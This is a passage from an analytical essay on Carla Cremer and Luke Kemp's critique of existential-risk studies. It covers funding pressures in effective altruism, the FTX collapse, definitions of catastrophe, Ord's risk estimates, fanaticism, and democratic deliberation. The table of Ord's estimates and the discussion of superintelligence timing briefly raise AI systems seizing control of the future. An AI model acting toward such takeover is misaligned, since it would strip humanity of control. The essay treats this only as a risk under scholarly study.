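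Torres later revealed on Twitter a role in writing an early version of the paper. Critics of Cremer and Kemp said that they should have disclosed this, and that it might explain the hostility, since Torres was by then in open conflict with the movement and the Forum had banned Torres's account. Cremer answered that Torres and Kemp had written a first draft before she joined in December 2020, and that she thought its tone and content needed to change completely. She and Kemp parted company with Torres, who had meanwhile published much of the material as the short book that Belfield reviewed. She said that the reviewers she had described did not know about this draft and never raised Torres as a co-author. She also admitted that she and Kemp went on without Torres partly because of how the paper was likely to be received, meaning that she expected effective altruists to discount an argument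 because of the name attached to it.

### How people censor themselves without a threat

A funder can discourage criticism without punishing anyone. In an invented example, a research centre gets £1.2 million of its £2 million a year from one foundation, and its director thinks there is a 5% chance that a junior colleague's paper will annoy the foundation enough to end the grant. The expected loss is 5% of £1.2 million, or £60,000 a year, roughly the cost of employing a junior researcher. The director gains little from the paper, so it seems prudent to advise against it, even though the director thinks there is a 95% chance that the foundation would do nothing.

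When researchers withhold a critical paper for fear of losing funding, nobody learns how the foundation would have reacted, so any misjudgement of the risk goes uncorrected. Applicants rarely learn exactly why they were rejected, so a single unexplained rejection can sustain a rumour that critics lose funding. A junior researcher who hears this warning from someone senior will probably take it for inside knowledge.

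The Forum discussion contained plenty of this kind of caution. One commenter used a pseudonym, fearing that open disagreement "would probably destroy any prospects" of a job or a grant in the movement. A critic quoted in *Who is uncomfortable critiquing who around EA*, a later Forum discussion, said that many of their readers were effective altruists who worked through the most demanding criticisms from beginning to end. But the critic had also been frightened at times, and remarked that tempers run hot when billions of dollars and people's life's work are at stake.

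Neglect can also look like hostility. From 2015 the philosopher Michael Plant urged GiveWell, the charity evaluator that many effective altruists rely on, to measure the good that charities do by asking people how happy they are. By his account, its staff raised vague objections that changed from year to year, and other effective altruists kept asking him what GiveWell thought. A researcher at Open Philanthropy replied that he had examined the subject in 2015, found weakly tested measures and unconvincing trials, and moved on. The researcher had disagreed on the merits, but Plant had no way of knowing that. Matters improved in 2021, after some of GiveWell's donors asked it for an opinion.

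Suppressed criticism is difficult to measure because the papers were never written. In January 2023 an anonymous group of effective altruists published a long critique called *Doing EA Better*. When readers asked for examples of suppressed work, the group answered that of course there were few. This is logically correct, but the group could have given the same answer if no work had been suppressed. An anonymous survey could provide better evidence by asking a large sample of researchers whether they had withheld or softened a criticism in the past few years, and comparing the answers of people with secure posts and people on short contracts. Until someone does this, the case for a chilling effect consists of Cremer's account and a fair number of anonymous comments, which make the effect credible but don't show how large it is.

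### Was the paper poorly argued?

A rival explanation of the reviewers' reaction is that the paper was weak. Rubi J. Hudson, commenting as "Rubi", argued this most fully. Hudson accepted the description of the techno-utopian approach but thought that Cremer and Kemp had tried to do too much at once, often asserting that a case against the approach existed and adding a citation or two. Hudson also thought they had ignored its defenders' answers. The main example was their statement that it was unclear why anyone would prefer differential technological development to simple bans. Hudson found it hard to believe that none of their more than 20 reviewers had explained why.

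Cremer replied that arguments for the policy existed but had little peer-reviewed evidence behind them, and that no other paper in the field had to answer every possible objection. She said that she and Kemp had not argued against the approach but had listed open questions, and that readers should treat the paper as something like a research agenda. Hudson answered that pointing out incorrect assumptions *is* arguing against something.

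Hudson was right about this. In their introduction, Cremer and Kemp clearly criticise the approach, calling it "too morally unrepresentative, methodologically flawed, and risky an approach to rely on". Their treatment of other authors also drew fair complaints. John Halstead thought they were unkind to longtermists over expected value, because Bostrom and other longtermists were the first to publicise the problem of tiny probabilities and vast stakes, and their institutes had since done much of the work on it. Others objected to the paper's account of Bostrom's views on surveillance. The paper's breadth is easier to defend, because anyone arguing that a field's ethics, definitions and policies all share one source has to discuss them all.

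Cremer named only one of her critical reviewers, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. She said he had called the paper polemical and had advised the pair both to concentrate on one part of it and to compare the approach with all its alternatives. She thought these suggestions had nothing in common except that neither would leave them with a critique. She did not say that he had tried to stop the paper. When another user speculated that "Rubi" was Ó hÉigeartaigh posting under another name, Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that he had only ever posted under his own name and asked the moderators to check. He added that he was on leave and had not read the current version, which he imagined was much better than the draft he had seen. Hudson confirmed that they were different people, and a moderator rebuked the accuser.

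Faults in the paper can explain why reviewers were harsh, or why some told the pair not to publish yet, but not a warning about grants. A scholar who thinks a paper is bad can say so without mentioning funding. Some of the funders who replied in public disagreed with much of the paper but saw no reason to suppress it.

### Proposals for reform

Cremer ended her post with a list of changes she said effective altruism needed to make, and later expanded it. The expanded list included full access for journalists, a survey of intellectual diversity, and a "counter foundation", with its own donors, to investigate the movement and other philanthropists. It also said that directors should not make strategic, funding and hiring decisions alone. Most of the discussion concerned four proposals in the original post.

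Cremer wanted to break up the large funding bodies and make each organisation less dependent on them. If six foundations each gave the centre £200,000 in the invented example, the expected loss from offending one of them would fall from £60,000 to £10,000. One commenter asked who would break up private foundations. Another thought that extra funders would either agree with each other, which would change little, or disagree so much that some would pay for work that others considered dangerous. A supporter replied that even like-minded funders were unlikely to all reject the same person for having upset somebody.

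That last reply assumes that the funders do not adopt one another's opinions. If all six did so, the expected loss would be £60,000 again. Something similar happened in effective altruism in 2022, when Beckstead launched the FTX Future Fund as a second large source of money for longtermist work. He described its work as "highly continuous with Open Phil's work" and its worldview as very similar, so the two funders held more or less the same opinion.

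Whistle-blower protection normally covers employees who report their own employer, and a commenter asked what it would mean across a movement of small organisations. British law protects workers who report crimes, dangers to health and similar wrongs, but it would not cover a scholar whose colleague had warned them not to publish a paper. The proposal to protect whistle-blowers is most useful for financial misconduct, where it would help to have an independent person to whom anyone in the movement could report.

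Hardly anyone opposed making grant decisions more open. Open Philanthropy already published its grants, usually within three months, but a list of successful applications does not show researchers who fear losing funding how the others were judged. To show that, funders would have to publish their reasons for rejecting applications, perhaps without names, or let an outsider compare how they treat critics and supporters.

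Cremer wanted ordinary members to have some control over how the movement distributes its funds. Her commenters liked the idea of pooling small donors' preferences, but not as a substitute for large donors with expert staff. The bluntest objection is the title of a Forum post from January 2023, "The EA community does not own its donors' money". Moskovitz and Tuna can spend their fortune as they please, and if giving to this field meant submitting to a vote of strangers, they could give to another. A supporter of reform replied that people who offer to analyse risk on behalf of all humanity must expect outsiders to ask who chose them. An opponent thought this created terrible incentives, and it is true that billionaires who spend their money on yachts do not face such demands.

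Donors have the right to decide how their own money is spent, but they can choose to share that decision, as some foundations do by giving communities a say in grants. Whether the public would decide well is a separate question that depends on the evidence about democratic judgement.

Funders would have to judge quality under all four proposals, as they would under any institutional design. Hudson argued that researchers who repeatedly produce bad work should eventually lose funding, and that if bad arguments could do harm, funders had a responsibility to reduce their reach. Several commenters objected strongly to the second claim. Declining to fund an argument is different from trying to keep people from hearing it, though the two may seem much the same to a researcher with only one possible funder.

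### FTX and its aftermath

In the months after the post, the movement had more money than it could easily spend. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022, hoping to give away at least $100 million in its first year. MacAskill (2022), in *EA and the current funding situation*, called the new wealth an enormous responsibility, and thanked Beckstead, Ord and Open Philanthropy's Claire Zabel, among others, for their comments on the draft. By the summer, a red-teaming contest was offering prizes for criticism, and a Forum user posted *Critiques of EA that I want to read*, a long list of suggestions for entrants. A prize helps to make up for the time and goodwill that a critic loses, but it does less for a researcher who fears the community's disapproval, because the judges belong to that community.

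Zabel later said that in this period Open Philanthropy was looking for more ways to spend money, experimenting with a default of funding projects that were ready to start, and hoping to give some influence to people outside its staff. One result was Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that it paid for as a conference centre at the suggestion of Owen Cotton-Barratt, Ord's co-author. Zabel assessed the grant for Open Philanthropy while serving, unpaid, on the board of the charity that received it. She said that both organisations knew this and that large funders often sit on such boards. The grant had not yet appeared on Open Philanthropy's website because of a backlog. None of this is scandalous by the standards of philanthropy, but it supports Cremer's description of a small circle of people who fund, advise and supervise one another.

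FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had taken billions of dollars from customers and is now serving a 25-year sentence for fraud. He had presented himself as an effective altruist who earned money in order to give it away. The Future Fund's staff resigned, including Beckstead and Avital Balwit, who had joined it after replying to Torres. MacAskill, the fund's adviser, also resigned. Organisations that expected grants from the fund suddenly lost them. Beckstead and MacAskill were also trustees of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed several of the movement's organisations. They recused themselves from all its decisions about FTX, and the charity commissioned an independent investigation.

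In January 2023 Vox published Cremer's *How effective altruists ignored risk*. She argued that people who specialised in risk had neglected the risks in their own institutions, which depended heavily on a few donors and a few trusted leaders. *Doing EA Better*, written by an anonymous group, reached a similar conclusion from research on collective intelligence. It argued that groups reason best when they are diverse, egalitarian and open to outside information, and that effective altruism was homogeneous, hierarchical and insular.

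Vollmer disagreed. He thought that the bankruptcy had been hard to foresee, despite some warning signs, and that taking the money had been the right decision at the time. He also expected a board of three people deeply committed to an organisation's mission to choose new members better than a board of nine who cared less. Cremer held almost exactly the opposite view, and the collapse of FTX does not settle which of them is right. No grant panel, however diverse, could have seen the accounts of a private exchange. But *Time* reported in March 2023 that leaders of the movement had heard warnings about Bankman-Fried's conduct since 2018. An independent channel for complaints might have taken those warnings further, and organisations with several donors would have lost less when FTX collapsed. Cremer's reforms would probably have limited the damage but not prevented the fraud.

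### Who pays now

After FTX the field leaned even more heavily on Open Philanthropy, which remained by far the largest funder of effective altruist work. The risks of this became clear in 2024, when Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, decided to stop funding several kinds of work, including research on the welfare of AI systems, right-of-centre AI policy and some speculative research on the long-run future. Open Philanthropy's staff could no longer use the couple's money for projects in these areas, even ones they admired. Good Ventures later agreed to consider some of these subjects again, case by case. Some futurists lost their funding, although Cremer's reviewers had feared that the donors would punish critics of futurism.

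Oxford University, not a donor, closed the Future of Humanity Institute, where Cremer had worked, in April 2024. Its Faculty of Philosophy had stopped the institute from hiring and raising money several years earlier. Academic employers can restrict research too, and university money can come with conditions.

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, as it took on more donors besides Moskovitz and Tuna. Much of the remaining private money comes from CSER's co-founder Tallinn and the cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Buterin and Jed McCaleb. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large part of the company that makes ChatGPT, has pledged $25 billion to health and to protecting society against the dangers of AI.

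MacAskill expects Anthropic's staff to donate once they can sell their shares. That would give the field more donors, as Cremer asked, but many of them would owe their fortunes to the companies whose products existential-risk researchers are supposed to assess. The reviewers of 2021 worried that a donor might dislike a criticism of Bostrom's philosophy, in which no donor had a financial stake. A researcher whose salary depends on gifts of Anthropic shares will have a better reason to worry about arguing that Anthropic should stop training its next model.

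## Can catastrophic risk be studied without first agreeing on what a good future is?

Donors' values can shape research on catastrophe, and so can the values of whoever defines the catastrophe. Defining it involves a moral choice, which Cremer and Kemp think the field's newer definitions make harder to notice. Bostrom names the future he has in mind, technological maturity, so readers can object to it. Ord refers only to humanity's "potential", and his definition with Cotton-Barratt refers only to "expected value". These terms sound neutral, but applying them requires deciding which futures are worth having.

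Suppose people have fewer children, and the world's population settles permanently at two billion instead of ten billion. Average well-being is 9 in the smaller world and would have been 6 in the larger one. A total utilitarian compares 18 billion with 60 billion, finds that 70% of the value has been lost, and calls the change an existential catastrophe. Someone who cares about average well-being accepts the same facts but sees a 50% improvement.

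Cremer and Kemp find a similar choice in Ord's account of collapse, which covers a permanent return to life without agriculture. They say he does not explain why farming, cities or states bring humanity closer to its potential, and people who value freedom or equality above wealth might not think they do. Hunting and gathering could feed only a small fraction of the people now alive, so almost everyone would condemn the transition. But Ord's definition also implies that the way of life that follows is bad, however well the survivors' descendants live.

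The definitions are also vague about how much potential humanity must lose and how certain it must be that the loss is permanent. Two careful researchers could therefore use the same definition and list different existential risks.

### Safety first, reflection later

Ord's plan for settling what humanity should aim at has three phases, quoted in *What is existential security*, an Effective Altruism Forum summary of this part of *The Precipice*. Humanity first reaches "existential security", in which existential risk is low and stays low. It then holds a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what kind of future would be best. It sets about achieving its potential only after this discussion.

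Ord uses "low" to describe the total risk over all time. If the risk stayed at 1% per century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average. If each century's risk were a tenth smaller than the last (1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on), the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be just over 90%. Ord compares the remaining risk to a budget that humanity must ration over its whole future.

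Cremer and Kemp object that Ord's plan is circular. An existential risk is a threat to humanity's potential, but the Long Reflection, which is supposed to work out what that potential is, begins only after the risks are under control. Until then, people would have to protect something they had not yet identified. Ord's risk budget illustrates the problem. Suppose there is a 5% chance that governments will permanently ban all new technology in the coming century. If such a ban is an existential catastrophe, this possibility uses up half of a 10% budget and preventing it is urgent. Otherwise it uses up nothing, and the ban might even be a good way of staying within the budget. Somebody has to decide whether the ban would be a catastrophe before the Long Reflection starts.

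One reply, which Cremer and Kemp partly accept, is that some outcomes are bad on almost any view. Hardly anyone wants to live through a nuclear winter, and researchers can work on preventing one without a theory of the ideal society. The same is true of extinction, though people condemn it for different reasons. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, like Kuhlemann, objects to the suffering it could cause. She and a total utilitarian could cooperate against an engineered pandemic but would disagree about a generation that freely and contentedly decided to have no children.

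Another reply is that keeping options open does not require a final goal. A teenager who has not chosen a career still has good reason to finish school. Ord treats humanity's potential as the whole set of futures open to it, so in the first phase people need only avoid closing off large parts of that set. This aim does not depend on the result of the Long Reflection, which largely answers the charge of circularity. The reply works less well when the futures in the set conflict.

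To decide whether a permanent social order would be a catastrophe, we need a view about which options are worth keeping. In *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord (2018)*, Ord imagined that the Nazis had founded an empire that lasted a thousand years, and then perhaps a million. That empire would be wrong on almost every moral view, and it would also close off options, since its subjects could never replace it. But a world constitution that abolished slavery for ever would close off options too, and few people would regret losing them. It is even harder to judge what Ord calls "desired dystopias", in which ideology or manipulation has corrupted people's choices. An outsider might see a world that permanently adopted a single religion as one of these, even if its believers thought it was a paradise.

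Technological stagnation is an even harder case. Most people would probably not regard a comfortable plateau as a disaster, so it is not an outcome that everyone condemns. A society that cared only about keeping its options open would often ban a new technology, because people can repeal a ban but cannot uninvent a technology. Ord, however, counts completely renouncing further technological progress among the desired dystopias, because he thinks it would guarantee our eventual destruction by natural hazards.

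That argument rests on facts, and his own figures partly support it. He puts the risk from all natural hazards at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate a society without new technology would last a million years on average, several times as long as our species has existed. But the society that Cremer and Kemp imagine lasts a billion years, or ten million centuries, and its chance of surviving that long would be about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. They reply that humanity might protect itself with present technology and more money, or develop defences against asteroids and volcanoes without developing everything else. NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into it, but nobody has yet shown that we could stop a super-eruption, so the plateau would probably need at least some further research.

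### Four subjects instead of one

Cremer and Kemp propose to divide the field's work into four subjects:

- **Extinction ethics:** whether human extinction would be bad, and why.
- **Existential ethics:** which forms of society and which futures are better than others, and so what would count as losing our potential.
- **Catastrophic risks:** what could cause a global catastrophe, and how likely it is.
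- **Extinction risks:** what could kill everyone, including the ways in which a smaller catastrophe might lead to that.

The first two are mainly philosophy and the last two mainly science. For example, a volcanologist can estimate how often super-eruptions happen without having an opinion about posthumans. Cremer and Kemp admit that values will always influence risk analysis to some extent, but they think researchers can reduce that influence by defining terms precisely and stating their assumptions.

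*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also proposes that "existential risk" should primarily mean the risk of human extinction. It criticizes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio for apparently using "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms, and Joseph Carlsmith's well-known essay on power-seeking AI for never defining existential risk. The proposed definition would remove much of the confusion, but researchers would then need another name for permanent tyranny.

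Even extinction is partly a question of values in this field. Bostrom's definition concerns "Earth-originating intelligent life". If digital minds or heavily modified descendants gradually replaced *Homo sapiens*, a transhumanist might welcome the change even though a biologist would call it an extinction. Cremer and Kemp avoid this ambiguity by proposing that researchers study the existing species, but that choice also requires deciding who matters.

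The division also leaves open how to set priorities. Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes, one that would cut the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points and another that would cut the chance of a permanent world tyranny by 0.5 points. Scientists might supply both figures without agreeing about anything else, but the government cannot choose without deciding how much worse extinction is than tyranny. Cremer and Kemp would leave such choices to public deliberation.

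### What Ord's one in six measures

Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years mixes the four subjects. He built it from separate estimates for each source of risk.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate | What it may include besides extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI that does not share human values | 1 in 10 | People survive, but AI systems control the future |
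| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Collapse without recovery |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | Any permanent loss of potential |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | Lasting dystopia |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Collapse without recovery |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Collapse without recovery |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | Collapse without recovery |
| All natural hazards | 1 in 10,000 | Collapse without recovery |

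If the risks are independent, they combine to about 18%, or close to one in six. The chance of extinction must be smaller, because every row may include outcomes that somebody survives, but we can't tell from the figures how much smaller. Michael Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, found the largest estimate, for AI, ambiguous about the kind of disaster it covers. It might include only systems that seize power for themselves, or also systems that obey a would-be dictator, in which case part of the estimate is for the risk of tyranny.

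The figures can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making nuclear war seem much less dangerous than it is. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000, but the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, fifty times higher. On his figures, humanity would eventually recover from 49 out of 50 such wars, although each might kill billions of people.

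Researchers can ask about the outcomes separately. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, held a long tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The median specialist gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 6% chance of extinction. The superforecasters' medians were 9% and 1%. The two groups still disagreed when asked these clearer questions, but about facts rather than the meaning of "potential".

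Ord warns that each of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. Aird thought even this was surprisingly confident for such a subject. Over half of Ord's total comes from AI, and if that estimate were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10, the total would fall to about 9%. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that doubts about an AI catastrophe weaken the case for longtermism and may make work on poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive. When Ord reviewed the risks about four years after his book came out, he again counted extinction together with every other permanent loss of humanity's potential.

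### Bostrom's calculation and fanaticism

If the stakes are as large as Bostrom thinks, even a tiny reduction in existential risk has a large expected value. His 2013 paper calculates this value twice. The more cautious calculation assumes that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future, and considers reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸. The expected gain is 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, or a hundred times a million, as he says.

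In the bolder version, his inputs do not yield the figure he states. A 1% chance of 10⁵² lives (10⁵⁴ years of life), multiplied by a 10⁻²⁰ reduction in risk, gives 10³⁰ lives, but he states only 10²⁰.

Others have repeated the passage with different inputs and the same conclusion. Cremer and Kemp give 10⁵⁴ people instead of years, which would make the gain 10³² lives. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), leaves out one "billionth of", which raises the gain to 10³⁹ lives. It is disturbing that none of these slips matters to the argument. Bostrom's stated result would still follow if the chance of his enormous future were one in a trillion instead of one in a hundred.

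For any certain benefit, however large, expected value reasoning requires a person to prefer some tiny chance of a still larger one. Philosophers call this "fanaticism". Someone who could save a billion lives for certain would have to let those people die if doing so cut existential risk by 10⁻²⁰.

This conclusion is surprisingly hard to avoid. Hayden Wilkinson, a philosopher who defends fanaticism, starts with a guaranteed benefit. Most people would give it up for a 99.9% chance of ten times as much good. They would probably then trade that for a slightly smaller chance of another tenfold gain. After about 46,000 such trades, each apparently reasonable, the chance of success is below 10⁻²⁰.

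Tarsney points out that the standard axioms of rational choice, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s, do not require anyone to maximise the expected number of lives saved. They allow any degree of caution. A person might, for example, score the saving of *n* lives as *n* / (*n* + 10¹⁰), which is always less than 1. Saving a billion lives for certain then scores about 0.09, while a 10⁻²⁰ chance of saving any number scores less than 10⁻²⁰, so she saves the billion. But this rule seems too timid, because she would also save a trillion people for certain, scoring 0.9901, rather than take a 99% chance of saving any larger number.

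Cremer and Kemp know of no pragmatic and consistent solution to fanaticism, and acknowledge that there are good arguments for it. Scholars in the field told them that the problem doesn't arise for advanced AI, because the risk is clearly high enough to justify action. Cremer and Kemp think this avoids the issue, since it gives no guidance on unlikely dangers. They suggest ignoring risks below some threshold of probability or plausibility. But which risks fall below a threshold depends on how we divide them up. If we ignore every danger less likely than 1 in 100,000, we will ignore fifty separate dangers of 1 in a million each, although the chance that at least one of them happens is about 1 in 20,000.

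A more practical problem is that nobody can detect a change of 10⁻²⁰ in the risk of extinction. A research grant might raise or lower the risk by that amount. Bostrom's figures make the grant worth 2 × 10²⁸ lives if we think it has a 51% chance of lowering the risk, and equally harmful if we think the chance is 49%. The decision to fund it would therefore depend on a guess that no evidence could correct.

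The calculation also depends on what happens in later centuries. David Thorstad, a philosopher and critic of longtermism, argues that people who think the risk is high should expect less benefit from reducing it. If the risk stays at one in six per century, humanity can expect to complete another five centuries. Eliminating this century's risk would raise that to six, a gain of perhaps ten billion lives, not 10⁵². To reach numbers like Bostrom's, we must also assume that humanity will become extremely safe afterwards, as Ord hopes it will in his first phase. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, defends that hope in the case of AI. It argues that humanity would face the danger from superintelligence once, not every century, and that a benign superintelligence might remove the other risks as well. That is possible, but it adds another guess to the calculation.

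### Counting only the living

Carl Shulman, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, and the Oxford philosopher Elliott Thornley think governments can avoid these difficulties. Their 2023 paper, *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argues that the usual longtermist argument "overshoots". It implies that if the loss of all future generations is overwhelmingly bad, governments should demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk. They might have to raise taxes on consumption, cut pensions and medical care, and build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. Shulman and Thornley call such a policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that no democratic government could adopt and maintain it. They cite no poll, but the survey in which Americans would make preventing extinction the top priority only if its probability were around 30%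 suggests they are right.

They propose ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead. Their example is a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and assume that the package would cut its probability by 0.1 percentage points. Since the world has fewer than nine billion people, each American's risk of death would fall by at least five-ninths of that, or about 0.055 points. Across 330 million Americans, this would save 181,500 lives on average. American agencies value saving a life by what people will pay to reduce their own risks. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure that the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, of which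 about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive.

The package therefore passes the test even if we give future generations no weight. The assumptions are deliberately cautious. If we instead assume a reduction of 0.5 points, a higher value per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion.

This argument also depends on a guess, here about the size of the risk, but a wrong guess would change the answer. On the cautious assumptions, the package breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley estimate the risk over the decade at 1.85%, so the package has to remove about a thirtieth of it. If the true risk were ten times smaller, the package would have to remove about a third, and a sensible government might decline to fund it.

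Shulman and Thornley's estimate of the risk is less independent of longtermism than it appears. They combine Ord's 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war to get at least 17% over the century. The first two figures are estimates of existential catastrophe, but Shulman and Thornley treat them as estimates of five billion deaths. As they say, this is probably too low for pandemics, but it may be too high for AI, because Ord's figure can include futures in which people survive under the control of machines. Separating catastrophe from lost potential, as Cremer and Kemp recommend, would have made this substitution clear.

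The American calculation leaves out lasting dystopia and stagnation almost completely, since neither need kill anyone. It also counts fewer than 4% of the lives the package would save, which average at least five million worldwide for a cut in risk of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley think there is a case for including foreigners. But if other governments used the same method for their own citizens, those in poor countries would put a lower price on each life, because people with less money can pay less to avoid danger.

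Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermists need not lose much by accepting this policy, because it would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist one. The cheapest measures achieve most of the reduction, and each makes the next less useful. Suppose that safer research and early detection would each halve a 1% risk from an engineered pathogen. Either measure alone would remove 0.5 percentage points, but adding the second would remove only another 0.25. Shulman and Thornley would also count what citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. An average of $5 a year from each American would provide $1.65 billion annually for refuges in which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation.

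Ord denies that longtermism has to demand too much. People can believe that everyone matters equally, whenever they live, and still limit the sacrifices that a government may force on its citizens. He suggests that the world might eventually spend 1% of its income on protecting its future, which would not be tyrannical. Their answer to him was that these more moderate views do not specify how much risk a government must remove for a billion dollars to be well spent. Other longtermists expect the agreement between the two policies to be temporary, because once governments have paid for all the cheap measures, only people who care about the far future will want to go further.

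Counting only living people does not always favour caution either. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) leaves future generations aside and asks when launching a superintelligent AI would be in the interests of people now alive. In his simplest model, they have 40 years left on average, and medicine developed by a successful superintelligence would give them 1,400. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means whenever *x* is below about 97%.

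Bostrom examines this standpoint without claiming that it is the whole truth, and he does not recommend accepting a 97% risk. His more detailed models often favour waiting for safer methods, usually for less than ten years. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long written about the dangers of AI, read the paper as mostly an argument for rushing and called that position "abhorrent".

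The 97% figure depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future the same as a year now. One of the later models discounts future years by 3% annually. Applying that rate to the simple choice, with the same average lifespans and a constant yearly chance of death, makes the 40 years worth about 18 present years and the 1,400 years worth about 33. The highest acceptable risk then falls from 97% to about 44%.

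## Would decisions about catastrophic risk be better if the public made them?

Bostrom's figures of 97% and 44% are limits on the risk someone might accept in return for a much longer life, but they do not settle who may accept such a risk on behalf of everyone else. Cremer and Kemp want the public to choose, and they think the policies existential-risk scholars propose should wait until ordinary citizens approve them.

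They take their definition of democracy from Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, who calls it "the rule of the cognitively diverse many". In a democracy, on her account, many people who think in different ways have equal power, discuss a question together and then combine their preferences, for example by majority vote. Cognitive diversity concerns how people approach a problem, so ten economists from ten countries might have less of it than a farmer, a nurse and an engineer from one village. Democracy comes in degrees. A referendum without public debate lacks deliberation, and a closed committee that argues for weeks before voting includes too few people. Opinion polls supply much of the evidence about what the public would do, but they involve neither deliberation nor a decision.

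Cremer and Kemp argue that people should choose the risks they bear, that diverse groups judge better, and that democracies block extreme measures.

### Choosing the risks one bears

Cremer and Kemp call preventing extinction a communal project because extinction would kill everyone. They say that anyone who excludes some views from that project needs compelling reasons. The argument resembles the case for informed consent in medicine. A surgeon needs the patient's permission to operate, even if the surgeon knows far more. Similarly, the public could have a right to decide about a dangerous technology even if it decided badly.

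Cremer and Kemp argue that the field already has influence, though scholars might say that they only explore ideas and leave the decisions to others. A report by the UN Secretary-General mentions existential risk, Boris Johnson referred to Ord when he was prime minister, and a think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has passed scholars' advice to the British government. Cremer and Kemp also think that the field fits Landemore's definition of an elite, which is a group with decision-making power that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce. The field fits this definition only loosely, because ministers can ignore their advisers and voters can remove the ministers.

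The comparison with consent has limits. A patient can refuse an operation, but a citizen who loses a vote about a worldwide risk has to bear it anyway. A national vote also excludes most of the people at risk. Suppose a country of 80 million people votes to allow an experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth. The expected loss is 8,000 lives, of which only 80 are in the country that voted. If those who bear a risk should choose it, a national vote falls almost as far short as a decision by the laboratory. No existing institution could hold a world vote, and the claims of people not yet born make the problem harder.

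Refusing one risk can also impose another. If a country bans a technology that would have cured a fatal disease, the patients bear the consequences, even if they voted against the ban. The argument therefore gives everyone a claim to be heard, but it does not provide a rule for weighing the people a technology might kill against the people who will die without it.

### Do diverse groups judge better?

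Cremer and Kemp also think democratic procedures have the best chance of finding the right answer, if there is one, to how present actions affect the long-term future. They rely on *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), in which the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page reported that a team picked at random from a pool of intelligent problem solvers did better than a team of the best individuals.

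Their main evidence is a computer simulation. The problem is a loop of 2,000 points with random heights, where a higher point represents a better answer. In the version that Grim, Singer and colleagues reproduced in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), each solver is an ordered list of three different numbers from 1 to 12, which makes 1,320 possible solvers. The solver (12, 4, 5) checks the point 12 steps ahead and moves there if it is higher. It then tries 4 steps, then 5, and repeats the cycle until no step helps. In a team, the next solver starts where the last one got stuck, and the team stops when nobody can improve the answer.

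Grim and colleagues ran this on 1,000 random landscapes. Teams of the nine best solvers reached an average height of 92.53, and teams of nine random solvers reached 94.82. The random team won 97.6% of the time, but by only about 2%. The best solvers tended to be alike. On one landscape, all nine used both 4 and 12, so they got stuck in many of the same places.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which Page popularised as "diversity trumps ability". In his account it has four conditions:

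1. The problem is so difficult that no solver always finds the best answer.
2. All the solvers are "smart", meaning that one could list the answers at which each of them gets stuck.
3. For every answer except the best, some solvers can find an improvement.
4. The pool of solvers is large, and each team has more than a handful of members.

Romaniega's *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) points out that this list is incomplete. A solver that turned every answer into the worst possible one would satisfy the second condition. The proof requires solvers that never make an answer worse. It also requires everyone to rank the answers identically, a single best solver, an unlimited supply of identical copies of each solver, and teams of copies that do no better than one copy.

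Romaniega gives a small example that meets the basic conditions. It has four possible answers, and each solver turns a starting answer into a final one.

| Starting answer | Score | Solver 1 ends at | Solver 2 ends at | Solver 3 ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | B | A | B |
| B | 0.50 | B | C | B |
| C | 0.75 | D | C | C |
| D | 1.00 | D | D | D |

Averaged over the four starting points, Solver 1 scores 0.75 and the others about 0.69 each, but Solver 1 gets stuck at B whenever it starts from A or B. The three solvers together never get stuck, because from A, Solver 1 moves to B, Solver 2 moves from there to C, and Solver 1 finishes at D. Ten copies of Solver 1 would get stuck at B just as one does, so the mixed team does better than a team made up only of the best solver.

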